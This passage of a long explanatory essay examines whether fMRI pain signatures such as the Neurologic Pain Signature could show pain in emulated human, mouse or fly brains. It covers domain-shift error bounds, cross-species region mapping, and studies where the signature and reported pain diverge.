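| Immature blood response | Less active, as in adults | The same pain as an adult | Wrong constants in the blood model |
| Immature inhibition | More active | Unknown, possibly stronger pain | Inhibitory synapses that are too weak |
| No expectation or context | Probably more active | Pain without an adult's worry or reassurance | Missing memories, or an unfamiliar virtual setting |

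All three lower the signature response. In the invented three-voxel brain, reversing the change in the third voxel lowered the response from 1.5 to 1.1. A baby with a response of 1.1 might feel less pain than an adult with a response of 1.5, the same amount, or more.

Electrical recordings don't depend on blood, so they could test the blood explanation. If the neurons in these regions became less active during a pinprick, the blood response would be at fault. If they became more active, researchers would still need to find out whether the extra activity adds to the pain, reduces it or has no effect. In adults, they would compare the activity with pain ratings, which newborns can't give. Duff and colleagues suggest applying the signatures to children aged six and older, who can rate their pain. This could show when the adult pattern appears, but not what the newborns felt.

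Other measures of infant pain can't settle the matter because they sometimes conflict. *Nociception and the neonatal brain* (Gursul, Hartley and Slater, 2019) reports that a sugar solution makes babies grimace less during a heel prick, yet in one experiment it did not change the brain's electrical response. The brain measure may have missed real pain relief, or sugar may only calm the baby, which would make grimacing a poor measure of pain. Gursul and colleagues favor the second explanation and recommend combining several measures, but that still requires a rule for when the measures conflict.

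Researchers can avoid the problem by using the stimulus as the label. *Premature infants display discriminable behavioral, physiological, and brain responses* describes a classifier that uses brain activity, behavior and bodily responses to distinguish noxious stimuli from harmless ones, with an accuracy of 76% to 84%. These labels are certain because the experimenters know which stimulus they applied. A laboratory could label an emulation's runs in the same way, but the resulting classifier would detect nociception, because the labels describe the stimulus and not the experience.

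### What can change between two brains

These problems are all forms of domain shift, but they have different remedies. Let x be an activation map and y the amount of pain. P(x) describes how often each map occurs, and P(y|x) describes how much pain goes with a given map.

With *changed inputs*, or covariate shift, P(x) differs between the two groups while P(y|x) stays the same. If a baby with a response of 1.1 feels what an adult with that response would feel, only the inputs have changed, and the NPS remains valid. An emulation's maps might be unusual because they contain no scanner noise or because the model has no hormones, but that alone would not make the signature wrong.

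With a *changed relation*, or concept shift, the same brain map corresponds to a different amount of pain. This happened with the babies if their blood response was misleading and a signature response of 1.1 in a baby reflects as much pain as 1.5 does in an adult. In an emulation, the relation could change because the model of the blood response is inaccurate, or because the simulated brain reproduces every spike but feels nothing.

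A *changed scale* makes every activation larger or smaller by the same factor. Strictly speaking, this alters both distributions, but one number can correct it. Wager and colleagues, for example, used pain ratings to refit their threshold for a new scanner. For a human emulation, a laboratory might instead compare the simulated response to a flashing light with the person's own response before death, and scale the emulation to match. This would work only if the factor were the same in the visual cortex as in the regions that matter for pain.

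The frequency of pain can change too. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) calls this label shift and lists it among the most popular assumptions about how two datasets differ. Suppose that one in 1,000 emulation runs is painful, and that the NPS threshold has 95% sensitivity and specificity. Then 1,000 runs would produce about 50 false alarms and one true one, so only about 2% of the alarms would be real. In an experiment where half the conditions are painful, 95% of the alarms from the same threshold would be real.

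*Factorizable joint shift revisited* also notes that nobody can meaningfully predict the labels in new data without an assumption about the type of shift. Collecting more maps doesn't remove the need for that assumption. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that when the two sets of inputs don't overlap, the standard measure of a changed relation between inputs and labels has no definite value. If no person ever produces a particular map, one can't ask whether it means the same pain in an emulation as in a person.

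Very young brains may already pose this problem. *The fetal pain paradox* describes how brain activity before birth depends heavily on the subplate, a temporary layer beneath the developing cortex. Adults don't have this layer, so a signature trained on adults has no weights for it.

### An error bound with a term that needs labels

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do on a new group. For a classifier h that answers "pain" or "no pain", the limit is:

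ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

Here ε_S(h) is the share of wrong answers in the source domain, such as human volunteers, and ε_T(h) is the share in the target domain, such as an emulation. The distance d measures how different the inputs are. The last term, λ, is the smallest total error that any one classifier of the same type could make across both domains:

λ = min over h′ of [ε_S(h′) + ε_T(h′)]

The simplest type for the NPS is a threshold on the signature response. For any range of responses, say 1.0 to 1.5, we can compare the share of human maps inside it with the share of emulated maps. The largest difference over all ranges is ½d, which is 0 if the two groups have the same distribution of responses and 1 if their responses never overlap.

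Measuring d requires no labels, and an emulation could supply as many maps as a laboratory had time to compute. Ben-David and colleagues add an allowance for having only a sample of m maps from each domain:

4√[(2D log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m]

D measures how flexible the type of classifier is and equals 1 for a simple threshold, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Han and colleagues analyzed 15,940 single trials. With that many maps from each domain and δ = 0.05, the allowance is about 0.16. This figure is optimistic because the formula assumes independent maps, and those trials came from only 295 people. If the laboratory considered every possible weighting of 10,000 voxels instead of one fixed signature, it would need nearly 700 million maps from each domain to reduce the allowance to 0.1.

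Unlabeled maps can't reveal λ, however many there are, because λ includes the error rate on the target, and measuring that rate requires knowing when the emulation is in pain. Suppose an emulation produces exactly the same maps as human volunteers, half of the conditions hurt the volunteers, and the NPS threshold is wrong about the volunteers 5% of the time. The table compares three possibilities for what the emulation feels.

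| What the emulation feels | Source error | ½d | λ | Actual error on the emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the volunteers | 0.05 | 0 | At most 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Nothing | 0.05 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pain only when the volunteers don't | 0.05 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The last row is far-fetched, but the first two are the possibilities people argue about. The two columns showing what a laboratory could measure are identical in every row.

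Most of the error bounds in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) contain a term that can't be estimated without target labels. Redko and colleagues also warn that making the two sets of inputs more alike may not be enough if no single classifier does well on both. If a laboratory adjusted its blood model until the emulated maps looked human, the distance between emulated and human maps would shrink, but λ might stay the same or even grow, because the adjustment could make the maps of painless conditions look like those of painful ones.

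The bound describes the worst case, so the NPS could still work even if the bound is high. Noiseless emulated responses might cluster in a narrow range, which would make d large without causing any mistakes. The researchers could then add simulated scanner noise and measure the distance again.

Chen and Xia extend this kind of bound from yes-or-no answers to predictions on a scale, such as pain ratings. They pair each source map with similar target maps. For errors in rating points, their bound is roughly:

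target error ≤ source error + L × (average distance between paired maps) + (average difference in pain between paired maps)

L is the most that a prediction can change when a map moves by one unit. For a weighted sum it is √Σwⱼ², which is about 0.62 in the invented brain. If emulated maps were on average two units from the human maps they are paired with, the middle term would add at most about 1.2 points of error. Pairing makes the last term meaningful even when the maps don't overlap, but we still need labels from the target to calculate it.

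Chen and Xia tested their method on a competition to predict the temperatures at which enzymes lose their shape. Models did badly on new enzyme families, mainly because the relation between features and temperature had changed. The researchers could tell this because someone had measured the temperatures. A human emulation that can talk might provide equivalent measurements for pain. If its reports were trustworthy, a hundred of them would be enough to estimate an error rate near 5% to within about four percentage points, without using the bound.

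### Finding the human regions in a mouse

A mouse brain will probably be emulated before a human one, because it has less than a thousandth as many neurons. But the bound above applies only if both domains have the same kind of input, so a laboratory would have to match the mouse's brain regions to human ones before using it.

Software can stretch an image of one human brain to fit another, and researchers have aligned mouse and vole brains the same way. Beauchamp, Yee and colleagues (2022), in *Whole-brain comparison of rodent and human brains using spatial transcriptomics*, consider such an alignment almost certainly impossible between mice and humans, whose last common ancestor lived about 80 million years ago. They compared gene activity instead. Using 2,835 genes that mice and humans share, they correlated the activity pattern in each of 67 mouse regions with the pattern in each of 88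 human regions.

This worked well for large divisions such as the cerebellum but poorly within the cortex. For example, a human movement area and a human visual area had almost the same pattern of correlations with the mouse regions (the two patterns correlated at 0.975). So Beauchamp and colleagues trained a neural network to recognize mouse regions from their gene activity, which made it emphasize the genes that distinguish regions. Comparing the species using the network's internal representation gave more precise matches, which were closer for areas that handle sensation and movement than for areas that combine many kinds of information.

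*A hierarchical framework for cortical and subcortical gray-matter parcellation* (Venkadesh, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares mice with marmosets and finds the same gradient in the brain's wiring. Its common atlas covers mice, rats, marmosets, macaques and humans. The table applies the atlas to some regions that matter for the NPS.

| Human region | NPS weights | Mouse counterpart in the atlas |
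|---|---|---|
| Thalamus | Mostly positive | Thalamus |
| Posterior insula | Mostly positive | Areas for taste and signals from the internal organs |
| Secondary somatosensory cortex | Mostly positive | Part of one undivided somatosensory territory |
| Posterior cingulate cortex | Mostly negative | Retrosplenial cortex |
| Inferior parietal lobule | Mostly negative | None |

The regions with positive weights have better counterparts in the mouse than the regions with negative weights. The newborns showed a similar divide, and the inferior parietal lobule was a problem for them too. Whether the mouse lacks this region depends partly on how it is defined. Some researchers describe a posterior parietal cortex in mice, but it overlaps with cortex that Venkadesh and colleagues assign to the lateral visual areas.

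*TransBrain* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents software that translates whole-brain maps between humans and mice in both directions. The human map in its *Basic use 2* has 127 values, one per region, and the mouse map in *Basic use 1* has 68. No one seems to have published an attempt to translate the NPS with it.

Such an attempt could either translate the mouse's activation map into human regions or translate the human weights into mouse regions. Suppose a table of numbers M, with 127 rows and 68 columns, converts a mouse map a into a human one, and w lists the human weights. Then the two routes give the same response:

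w · (Ma) = (Mᵀw) · a

Software that calculates each direction separately may not satisfy this equation. A laboratory could run both routes and treat any large disagreement as a sign that the translation was unreliable.

Even a consistent translation would lose much of the signature. The NPS relies partly on the pattern of weights within each region, which one number per region can't represent. Regions that are separate in humans may also merge. In Beauchamp and colleagues' data, the mouse's caudoputamen was equally similar to the human caudate and putamen. If these had weights of 0.3 and −0.2, and M copied the mouse's activity to both, the caudoputamen would have a weight of 0.1, so strong activity there would hardly affect the response.

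Gene-based translation also assumes that regions with similar gene activity do similar things during pain. *A triple-network organization for the mouse brain* describes a version of the method for scans, which expresses a mouse activity map as a weighted sum of 3,218 gene maps, then applies the same weights to human gene maps covering 81 regions. This produces a plausible-looking human map for any mouse activity, whether or not a person in the same situation would show that pattern.

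### Training a signature on mice

Training new weights on living mice and applying them to the emulated mouse would probably be better. The maps would then come from the same species, and no one would have to match human regions, such as the inferior parietal lobule, to regions in the mouse brain. Scientists have scanned rats and mice during noxious stimulation since the 1990s and commonly see responses in the thalamus and somatosensory cortex, often with the cingulate and insular cortex as well. A broadly similar set of regions responds in monkeys, whose brains correspond much more closely to ours.

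Much of this imaging used anesthetized animals, because awake animals move and are frightened by the scanner's noise and confinement. A classifier trained on anesthetized mice would learn the brain activity that nociception produces in animals that probably feel little or nothing. Scanning awake animals would avoid this, but they would need weeks of training to lie still, and the stress of the scanner might alter their pain.

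The labels would have to come from behavior. Grimacing and paw withdrawal are easy to score, though a withdrawal can be a spinal reflex without felt pain. Choices over time are more informative. Rats with a nerve injury come to prefer a chamber where they received pain relief, while uninjured rats given the same drug usually don't. This suggests the injured rats had an unpleasant state that the drug removed. A team could scan such animals with and without the drug and train weights on the difference.

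They would also need harmless but alarming conditions, such as a loud noise or the smell of a predator, to check that the weights responded to more than fear or arousal. Even then, the claim that the signature measured pain would depend on an analogy between the rodent's behavior and ours. Someone who accepts that analogy for living mice could reasonably use the signature to compare conditions in an emulated mouse, but the results would give a skeptic no new reason to accept the analogy.

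### Flies

The NPS can't be applied to a fly, which has no cortex, insula or thalamus, so none of the weights has an activation to multiply. Scientists do compare some parts of the fly's brain with ours by function. The central complex, for example, helps to select movements, somewhat as the basal ganglia do in mammals. But these comparisons don't specify which fly neurons should take the weight of a particular human voxel.

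The blood model makes no sense for a fly either. Insects carry oxygen to their tissues through air tubes rather than on hemoglobin in blood, so a living fly has no BOLD signal for an emulation to reproduce. Its whole brain would also fit many times over into one voxel of a human scan.

Flies have nociception, and researchers know its circuits best in larvae. Sensory neurons with branching endings cover the larva's body wall and respond to damaging heat, harsh poking and intense short-wavelength light. When a parasitic wasp stabs the larva, these neurons fire and the larva rolls sideways in a corkscrew motion, which can dislodge the wasp. Artificially activating the neurons produces the same rolling, and silencing them largely prevents it.

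The signal passes from these neurons to cells in the nerve cord called Basins. Some Basins also receive information about vibration, and a larva is more likely to roll when vibration accompanies the noxious signal. One route from the Basins stays within the nerve cord and another goes through the brain. Both lead to a few cells called Goro neurons, which can trigger rolling when activated on their own.

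Adult flies show more than a fixed reflex. After losing a leg, they try to escape from temperatures that uninjured flies tolerate, and they still do so after the wound heals. This sensitivity involves a loss of inhibition in the nerve cord, which resembles one mechanism of chronic pain in mammals. Flies also learn to avoid an odor that came before an electric shock and to approach one that came as the shock ended. Some of the dopamine neurons that signal punishment in this learning are well mapped, so an emulation could show whether signals from a noxious stimulus reach them.

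That would be much more direct than anything the NPS could provide. If a model included the nerve cord, as the 2026 map of the male fly does, a laboratory could stimulate simulated nociceptors and follow the activity cell by cell toward escape or learning. It could also test whether an earlier injury made the response stronger. But the experimenters would have to decide in advance which activity to count as a sign of pain, because there are no pain ratings from flies to train on.

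## When the signature and felt pain come apart

Suppose every step of the transfer worked, and an emulated person's signature response matched what a scanner would have measured in the original person in the same situation. The laboratory would then know about as much as a researcher who scanned that person without asking how they felt. Researchers can ask living people how they feel, and several teams have looked for cases where the answer disagrees with the NPS response.

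### Breathlessness and finger tapping

In *Investigating the specificity of the neurologic pain signature* (2021), Harrison, Hayen and colleagues looked for cases where the signature responds without pain. They had 40 volunteers breathe through a mouthpiece in a 7 tesla scanner and sometimes made it hard to inhale, showing a warning shape on the screen 5 to 15 seconds beforehand. On other trials, the volunteers tapped their right thumb against their fingers. A second experiment repeated the breathing task with 19 people in a 3 tesla scanner on two days, once with the opioid remifentanil and once with saline.

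None of these tasks would normally hurt, but people on saline rated the hard breathing 61 out of 100 for unpleasantness, compared with 10 for normal breathing.

| Condition | Compared with | People | Average NPS response | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger tapping | Rest | 40 | 70.5 | 1.44 |
| Hard breathing | Normal breathing | 40 | 54.6 | 0.90 |
| Waiting for hard breathing | Cue for normal breathing | 40 | 53.2 | 0.81 |
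| Hard breathing, saline | Normal breathing | 19 | 37.8 | 0.82 |
| Waiting, saline | Cue for normal breathing | 19 | 34.8 | 0.68 |
| Hard breathing, remifentanil | Normal breathing | 19 | 12.8 | 0.46 |
| Waiting, remifentanil | Cue for normal breathing | 19 | 31.7 | 1.16 |

All of these responses were significantly above zero except the one to hard breathing with remifentanil. Cohen's d here is the average response divided by the standard deviation across people. If the responses follow a bell curve, a d of 1.44 means that about 93% of people have a higher response when tapping their fingers than when resting, so a forced-choice test between the two would nearly always classify tapping as the more painful condition.

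Someone worried about suffering might accept a positive NPS result during breathlessness, which can be terrifying. An emulated brain that received no signals from lungs might even feel something like breathlessness. A positive result during finger tapping is harder to justify. If an emulation controlled a virtual body, a laboratory would have to compare conditions with about the same amount of movement, or the NPS might only show which condition involved more.

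The signature's response to hard breathing was 66% lower with remifentanil than with saline, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). If the drop is real, it complicates the test of a virtual painkiller, because a response that fell after the simulated drug might have come from something other than pain.

Neither experiment included a painful stimulus, so pain might have produced a much higher response in the same people. The dorsal posterior insula, a part of the signature that receives nociceptive signals, also did not respond positively in any condition. Harrison and colleagues suggest that a better classifier might require particular areas to respond together. In a weighted sum, strong activity in the thalamus can make up for a lack of response in the posterior insula, but a rule that required both areas to respond would prevent this. Activity in the posterior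 insula probably isn't enough to identify pain by itself, though. According to Scientific American's *The Battle over Pain in the Brain*, researchers have found that the area also responds to some painless stimuli.

### Watching other people in pain

In *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016) compared felt pain with vicarious pain, the response to seeing someone else hurt. Their 28 volunteers received heat of 46, 47 or 48 °C on the left forearm or foot. They also looked at pictures of injured hands and feet and imagined the injuries happening to themselves. On average, they rated the heat and the pictures about equally intense.

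In every volunteer, the NPS response was higher for the strongest heat than for the weakest, and higher for heat than for the pictures. But the response was higher for the pictures people rated most painful than for those they rated least painful in only 32% of volunteers, which is not significantly different from guessing.

The team then trained a second signature on the pictures. It ranked the pictures correctly in all 28 volunteers but did no better than chance with the heat. Because each kind of stimulus affected only one of the signatures, Krishnan and colleagues argue that the two can't both be measuring something general, such as attention.

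The average NPS response to the pictures was below zero because the pictures activated regions where the signature has negative weights, including visual areas. These weights therefore account for some of the NPS's ability to distinguish the pictures from pain. However, they also caused problems in newborns, lack good counterparts in mice and depend on the least reliable part of the blood model. A laboratory that left them out might get more false alarms from things the emulation merely saw or thought about.

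Li, Racey and colleagues (2024) reported more mixed results in *Can the neural representation of physical pain predict empathy for pain*. They compared painful pictures with matching harmless ones, whereas the 2016 study had used only painful pictures. They also separated out people who say they feel pain when they see someone hurt, perhaps a quarter of the population. The NPS response was higher for the painful pictures in 45 of 57 such people (79%) and in 25 of 43 others (58%). In another group of 71 people that had not been sorted this way, the NPS response did not differ significantly between painful and harmless pictures.

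The 79% may reflect real pain. These people typically rate their vicarious pain at about 3 out of 10, and if they are right, the NPS detected pain that had no physical cause. It may instead have detected arousal or distress, which *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* (2025) gives as a possible explanation for brain responses common to felt and observed pain. Both explanations would also be possible if an emulated person reported the same thing.

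### People who cannot feel pain

We can be more certain that someone is not in pain if they have never felt any. For *The “pain matrix” in pain-free individuals*, Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues (2016) scanned two people born with mutations that disable Nav1.7, a sodium channel that nociceptive nerve fibers need to send signals. Both have a normal sense of touch. The team pricked the back of each person's right hand 24 times, with more than three times the greatest force used on the newborns in Oxford, and did the same to four healthy people of similar age.

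Both groups rated the pinpricks about equally intense, at 4.6 and 4.4 out of 10. The four healthy people rated the pain at 3.2 on average, while the two pain-free people felt none. Yet both pain-free people had significant activity in the "pain matrix", a set of regions that usually respond to painful stimuli. The team found no significant difference between the groups in these regions as a whole, or in the thalamus, insula, anterior cingulate or secondary somatosensory cortex separately. With so few people, only a very large difference could have reached significance, so the activity in the pain-free people is better evidence that these regions can respond without felt pain.

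Salomons and colleagues compared the average activity in each region without applying the NPS weights, and the same average can produce very different signature responses. For example, in a region with two voxels weighted 0.6 and −0.2, activations of 2 and 1 give a response of 1.0, while activations of 1 and 2 give 0.2, although the average is 1.5 both times. The study therefore shows that these regions can be active without pain, but not that the NPS would have given a false positive. Calculating the signature response from the same scans would test that much more directly.

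Tor Wager, who led the development of the NPS, told Scientific American that the team should have measured how much activity rose in the healthy people as the stimulus got stronger, then looked for the same rise in the pain-free people. This would have helped separate pain from the touch that both groups felt.

### Pain and relief that the signature misses

A placebo can change how much pain people report while the stimulus stays the same. In *Placebo Effects on the Neurologic Pain Signature* (2018), Zunhammer, Bingel and Wager pooled individual scans of 603 healthy people from 20 studies. Most participants received painful heat, electric shocks or laser pulses, with and without a treatment such as an inert cream that they believed might help.

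The NPS detected the painful stimulation itself very well, with a positive response in 575 of the 603 people. The average effect size was 2.30, well above the 1.44 for finger tapping, although the studies differ too much for a precise comparison.

Placebos lowered pain ratings by 0.66 standard deviations but the NPS response by only 0.08. Even among people whose reported relief was above their study's median, the NPS response fell by only 0.22 standard deviations.

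If the placebos really reduced pain, the NPS missed most of the relief. But participants knew they had received a treatment, and some may have reported less pain because they thought they were supposed to. Zunhammer and colleagues rated the risk of such bias as high. They think placebos mainly affect how the brain evaluates pain and have much less effect on how it processes nociceptive signals. Either way, the NPS would be a poor test of whether reassurance had helped an emulated patient.

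Brain damage could cause a more serious miss. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes someone who had lost much of the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala on both sides. The patient still felt pain, sometimes excessively, and showed it through words, facial expressions, vocalizations, withdrawal and bodily reactions. Parts of the insula and cingulate have some of the most important positive weights in the NPS, and destroyed tissue produces no BOLD response, so the patient's signature response would probably be low even during severe pain.

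### Chronic pain

Chronic pain is hard to measure with the NPS because someone whose back always hurts may have no pain-free state to compare with. Chronic pain may also involve different brain areas from pain caused by an outside stimulus. *Brain activity associated with pain in inherited erythromelalgia* examined people with a genetic disorder that causes attacks of burning pain, and found that attacks with no outside stimulus engaged areas involved in valuation and learning.

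Researchers often use functional connectivity instead, which measures how closely the BOLD signals of different regions rise and fall together. This might suit an emulation, because doubling one region's signal doesn't change its correlation with another's. The regional errors of scale that can reverse a forced-choice test would therefore not affect the result, but errors in timing would.

The clearest success so far involved only two patients, both with fibromyalgia, a disorder that causes widespread pain. Neuroscience News' *AI Decodes the "Brain Fingerprint" of Chronic Pain* describes the 2026 study, in which researchers scanned both patients repeatedly over more than six months. The patients rated their pain throughout the scans, and the researchers trained a separate connectivity model for each of them. The predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.40 to 0.61 in one patient and 0.51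 to 0.65 in the other, depending on whether the model tracked changes over minutes or between sessions.

Neither patient's model worked on the other patient, so a single signature may not fit everyone. Two patients are too few to show how much chronic pain patterns vary in general. The models also failed when trained on the amount of data that such studies usually collect.

A better plan for a human emulation may be to scan the person for months while they are alive, train a classifier on their own pain ratings and apply it to the emulation. Researchers would not need to assume that the person's brain activity during pain resembles other people's. However, the emulation's connectivity would have to match the original brain's very closely, and the classifier might fail if the emulation later developed a new kind of pain.

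Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BrainPilot*, also tried to apply a connectivity signature of experimental pain to patients. They gave the task to a team of AI agents, which trained the signature on scans of 48 people during sustained experimental pain and during rest. The scans covered 279 brain regions, which form 38,781 pairs. In a preliminary test on ten of the people, who were held out of training, predicted and reported pain correlated at 0.58.

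The agents then applied the signature to people with back pain, in four combinations of patient group and task. It predicted severity significantly in only one, spontaneous pain in people whose back pain had started fairly recently. The correlation was 0.333, which accounts for about 11% of the variation in severity. The other three correlations were positive but not significant. The significant result (p = 0.0048) would survive a standard correction for four tests, so it probably isn't a fluke, but a correlation this small is a weak basis for judging any individual's pain.

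The signature did better at telling patients with chronic back pain from healthy people. A randomly chosen patient would score higher than a randomly chosen healthy person 79% of the time in a Japanese group and 70% in a British one. But patients and healthy people may also differ in medication, sleep and mood, so this doesn't show that the signature was detecting pain.

### Internal organs and the spinal cord

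The NPS does respond to some kinds of pain that are very unlike heat on the forearm. *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* applied it to 165 people from seven studies, 98% of whom had a positive response. In four of the studies, researchers inflated a balloon in the esophagus, stomach or rectum.

| Stimulus | People | Forced-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|
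| Stomach | 15 | 87% |
| Rectum, first study | 15 | 93% |
| Rectum, second study | 29 | 97% |
| Esophagus | 30 | 100% |
| Pressure on the vulva | 15 | 100% |
| Heat, two studies | 28 and 33 | 100% |

In the three stomach and rectum studies, people with a stronger NPS response also tended to report more pain or discomfort. The correlation was 0.40, which is higher than usual for NPS comparisons between people.

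The same researchers tested the NPS on a separate set of 18 studies, each with 15 people. Six of the studies involved pain, and the other twelve involved negative emotion or tasks that demanded mental control. Using cosine similarity let the researchers apply a single threshold to scans from many laboratories. It identified 73% of the people in pain and correctly rejected 92% of the others. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the team chose the threshold that worked best on the same data. None of the control tasks involved hard breathing or finger tapping.

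If these rates held for an emulation with a 50% chance of being in pain, a response above the threshold would raise that probability to about 90%. A response below it would lower the probability only to about 23%, because the test misses more than a quarter of people in pain. Tim Salomons told Scientific American that the most dangerous use of brain imaging is "to rule out that somebody is in pain". Ruling out pain this way would be especially dangerous with an emulation that could not object.

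A newer classifier may be more specific to pain. *Corticospinal Model Offers New Way to Predict Pain* (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2026) describes a classifier that combines BOLD signals from the brain and the spinal cord. Kong Yazhuo's group trained it on heat pain in healthy people, and it also predicted how much electrical pain hurt. It did not predict itch intensity or people's empathy ratings when they watched someone else in pain.

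The signature also tracked the relief people got from mild electrical stimulation of the nerves through the skin. In patients with irritable bowel syndrome, it tracked relief after electroacupuncture, but it predicted pain severity before treatment only in those with a milder form of the illness.

A laboratory could not apply this pattern to an emulation without a spinal cord, because there would be no activity to multiply by the spinal weights. It could use a brain-only model instead, but such models predicted pain less well in the same study. This loss might matter less for an emulation, because some of the benefit of scanning the cord probably comes from measuring the nociceptive signal on its way to the brain, and a laboratory that fed this signal into an emulated brain would already know it exactly.

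### A component of pain, or salience?

The disagreement over what the NPS measures began with the regions it relies on. Iannetti, Salomons and colleagues (2013), in *Beyond metaphor*, argued that activity in the pain matrix is mostly not specific to pain. Mouraux and Iannetti (2018), in *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain*, extended the argument to attempts to measure pain from brain activity. Painful stimuli in experiments are usually intense and salient, meaning that they grab attention. Loud sounds, bright flashes and strong touches can activate many of the same regions without hurting. A classifier trained to separate strong heat from mild warmth may therefore be detecting intensity or salience, and its output would still correlate with pain ratings.

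The criticism is still current. *From the Pain Matrix to Functional Networks*, a 2026 review, describes responses in these regions as highly sensitive to novelty, expectation and attention. The erythromelalgia study adds that activity in the visual cortex can be enough to predict acute pain, although this area receives no direct nociceptive input. People may look harder or become more alert when something hurts, which may explain both this result and why part of the visual cortex has positive weights in the NPS.

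Wager's main reply is that the critics' evidence concerns whole regions, while the NPS depends on the pattern within and across them. He told Scientific American that "measuring the blobs" is not enough. The NPS also responded weakly to the photographs of ex-partners in 2013 and the pictures of injuries in 2016. Both are very salient, so the NPS should have responded strongly to them if it measured only salience.

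This answers the simplest version of the objection well, but photographs are a poor match for heat on the skin. A critic could still say that the NPS tracks the intensity of whatever is happening to the body. The best control would be a painless bodily sensation that felt as strong as the pain. *Brain regions preferentially responding to transient and iso-intense painful or tactile stimuli* (2019) used this control, matching pain and touch for perceived intensity on every trial. Touch activated the same areas as pain, and activity in all of them rose with perceived intensity. With intensity matched, some areas still responded more strongly to pain and others to touch.

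Liang, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Spatial Patterns of Brain Activity Preferentially Reflecting Transient Pain and Stimulus Intensity*, trained classifiers on whole patterns of brain activity from painful and painless stimuli with the same intensity and salience. The classifiers could tell the two apart, which shows that brain scans contain information about pain beyond intensity and salience. Mouraux and Iannetti, two of the leading critics, were on the team. It is less clear whether the NPS uses that information, because it was trained to distinguish stronger heat from weaker heat. A laboratory planning to scan an emulation would do better to start with a classifier trained on matched stimuli.

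The NPS's developers don't claim that it captures the whole experience of pain. Reddan and Wager, in *Modeling Pain Using fMRI*, describe pain as the product of several processes, including sensation, emotion and thought, and treat the NPS as one model among several. Harrison and colleagues, whose team included Wager, write that such signatures measure particular processes that contribute to pain and do not "measure pain" itself. *The Anatomy of Suffering* goes further and recommends that researchers stop dividing experiences into pain and non-pain and study their components instead.

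On this view, the small effect of placebos on the NPS is expected, because the signature mostly tracks nociceptive processing and placebos mostly act elsewhere. But almost any mismatch between the signature and felt pain could be attributed to some other component. The view is most convincing when it makes a prediction that could fail, such as that opioids will lower the NPS response much more than placebos do.

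Salience doesn't explain why tapping one's fingers produced a stronger response than struggling to breathe, and a component specific to nociception wouldn't respond to tapping at all. It seems most likely that the NPS mainly tracks nociceptive processing but also responds to activity involved in sensing and moving the body. A high response from an emulation would therefore be less useful than it first appears, because the laboratory could already trace nociceptive processing through the simulated fibers.

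### Does changing the pattern change the pain?

All of this evidence is correlational. If a signature captures something that produces pain, changing the pattern should change how much people hurt. Berman, Cushing and colleagues tested this on 16 people in *Modulating subjective pain perception with decoded Montreal Neurological Institute-space neurofeedback* (2024), but with SIIPS1 instead of the NPS. They chose SIIPS1 because it reflects psychological influences on pain, which they expected people to control more easily than nociceptive processing.

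On three consecutive days, the participants lay in the scanner and tried to make a circle on the screen grow. A larger circle earned them more money. They did not know that its size depended on their SIIPS1 response, and nobody told them how to control it. For seven people the circle grew when the response rose, and for nine it grew when the response fell. They did 128 painless trials a day. The team measured the participants' heat pain before and after the training.

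The group rewarded for lowering their SIIPS1 response learned to do so, and their NPS response did not change. The other group did not learn to raise theirs. After training, people in the first group with lower SIIPS1 responses also reported less pain. Expectation probably doesn't explain the difference between the groups, since nearly everyone in both believed they were learning to reduce pain-related activity.

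The result is encouraging but limited. The link with pain ratings is a correlation among nine people, and someone who relaxed more successfully might have had both a lower NPS response and less pain. The study also did not test whether the NPS response affects pain. Partly because of their earlier work on fear, Berman and colleagues think changing the NPS response might well have no direct effect on experience.

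Neurofeedback is also imprecise, because people can reach the same BOLD pattern by changing the activity of different neurons. The University of Reading said in its statement on the study of pain-free people that nobody had yet established a causal relationship between neuronal activity and the sensation of pain. It called for animal research in which scientists can measure and modify individual cells.

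## Pain signals read from single cells and implanted electrodes

For years, neuroscientists have watched individual cells in mice respond to a painful stimulus, then switched those cells off to see how the animal's behavior changes. In people, surgeons have implanted electrodes that pick up the electrical activity of small patches of brain. Unlike the NPS, neither method depends on blood flow, so the results may suit an emulation better.

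### What a voxel hides

Fudan's Digital Brain divides 16.33 billion simulated cortical neurons among 19,570 voxels, or about 834,000 per voxel. Suppose a voxel contains 5,000 neurons (group A) that fire faster during painful heat, 5,000 (group B) that fire faster during harmless warmth, and 824,000 that respond to neither.

| Neurons | Number | Spikes per second, painful heat | Spikes per second, warmth |
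|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5,000 | 20 | 5 |
| Group B | 5,000 | 5 | 20 |
| All others | 824,000 | 5 | 5 |
| **Voxel average** | 834,000 | **5.09** | **5.09** |

If the BOLD signal follows the average spike rate, this voxel can't help distinguish painful heat from warmth. Someone who could read the individual cells could tell them apart by subtracting B's rate from A's, which gives +15 during painful heat and −15 during warmth. More accurate blood-flow constants wouldn't make the voxel more useful unless A and B were cell types with different effects on blood vessels.

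Two real groups would rarely balance exactly. If each of the 10,000 responsive cells had an even chance of belonging to either group, one group would typically outnumber the other by about 100. The voxel averages would then differ by 0.0018 spikes per second, or 0.04%, far too little for a scanner to detect. An emulation could calculate the difference exactly, but the NPS weights would not help interpret it, because they came from scans that could not detect such differences and because which group was larger would vary at random from person to person.

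Some of the cells that matter for pain are also scarce. Penn Arts & Sciences' *Being Hungry Shuts Off Perception of Chronic Pain* describes about 300 brain cells that let a hungry mouse ignore lasting pain and look for food, while its response to acute pain stays intact. If 300 cells in one of the Digital Brain's voxels each fired 20 extra spikes per second, the voxel's average firing rate would rise by only 0.007 spikes per second. The comparison is rough because people probably have more of these cells than mice do.

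### Amygdala cells and the unpleasantness of pain

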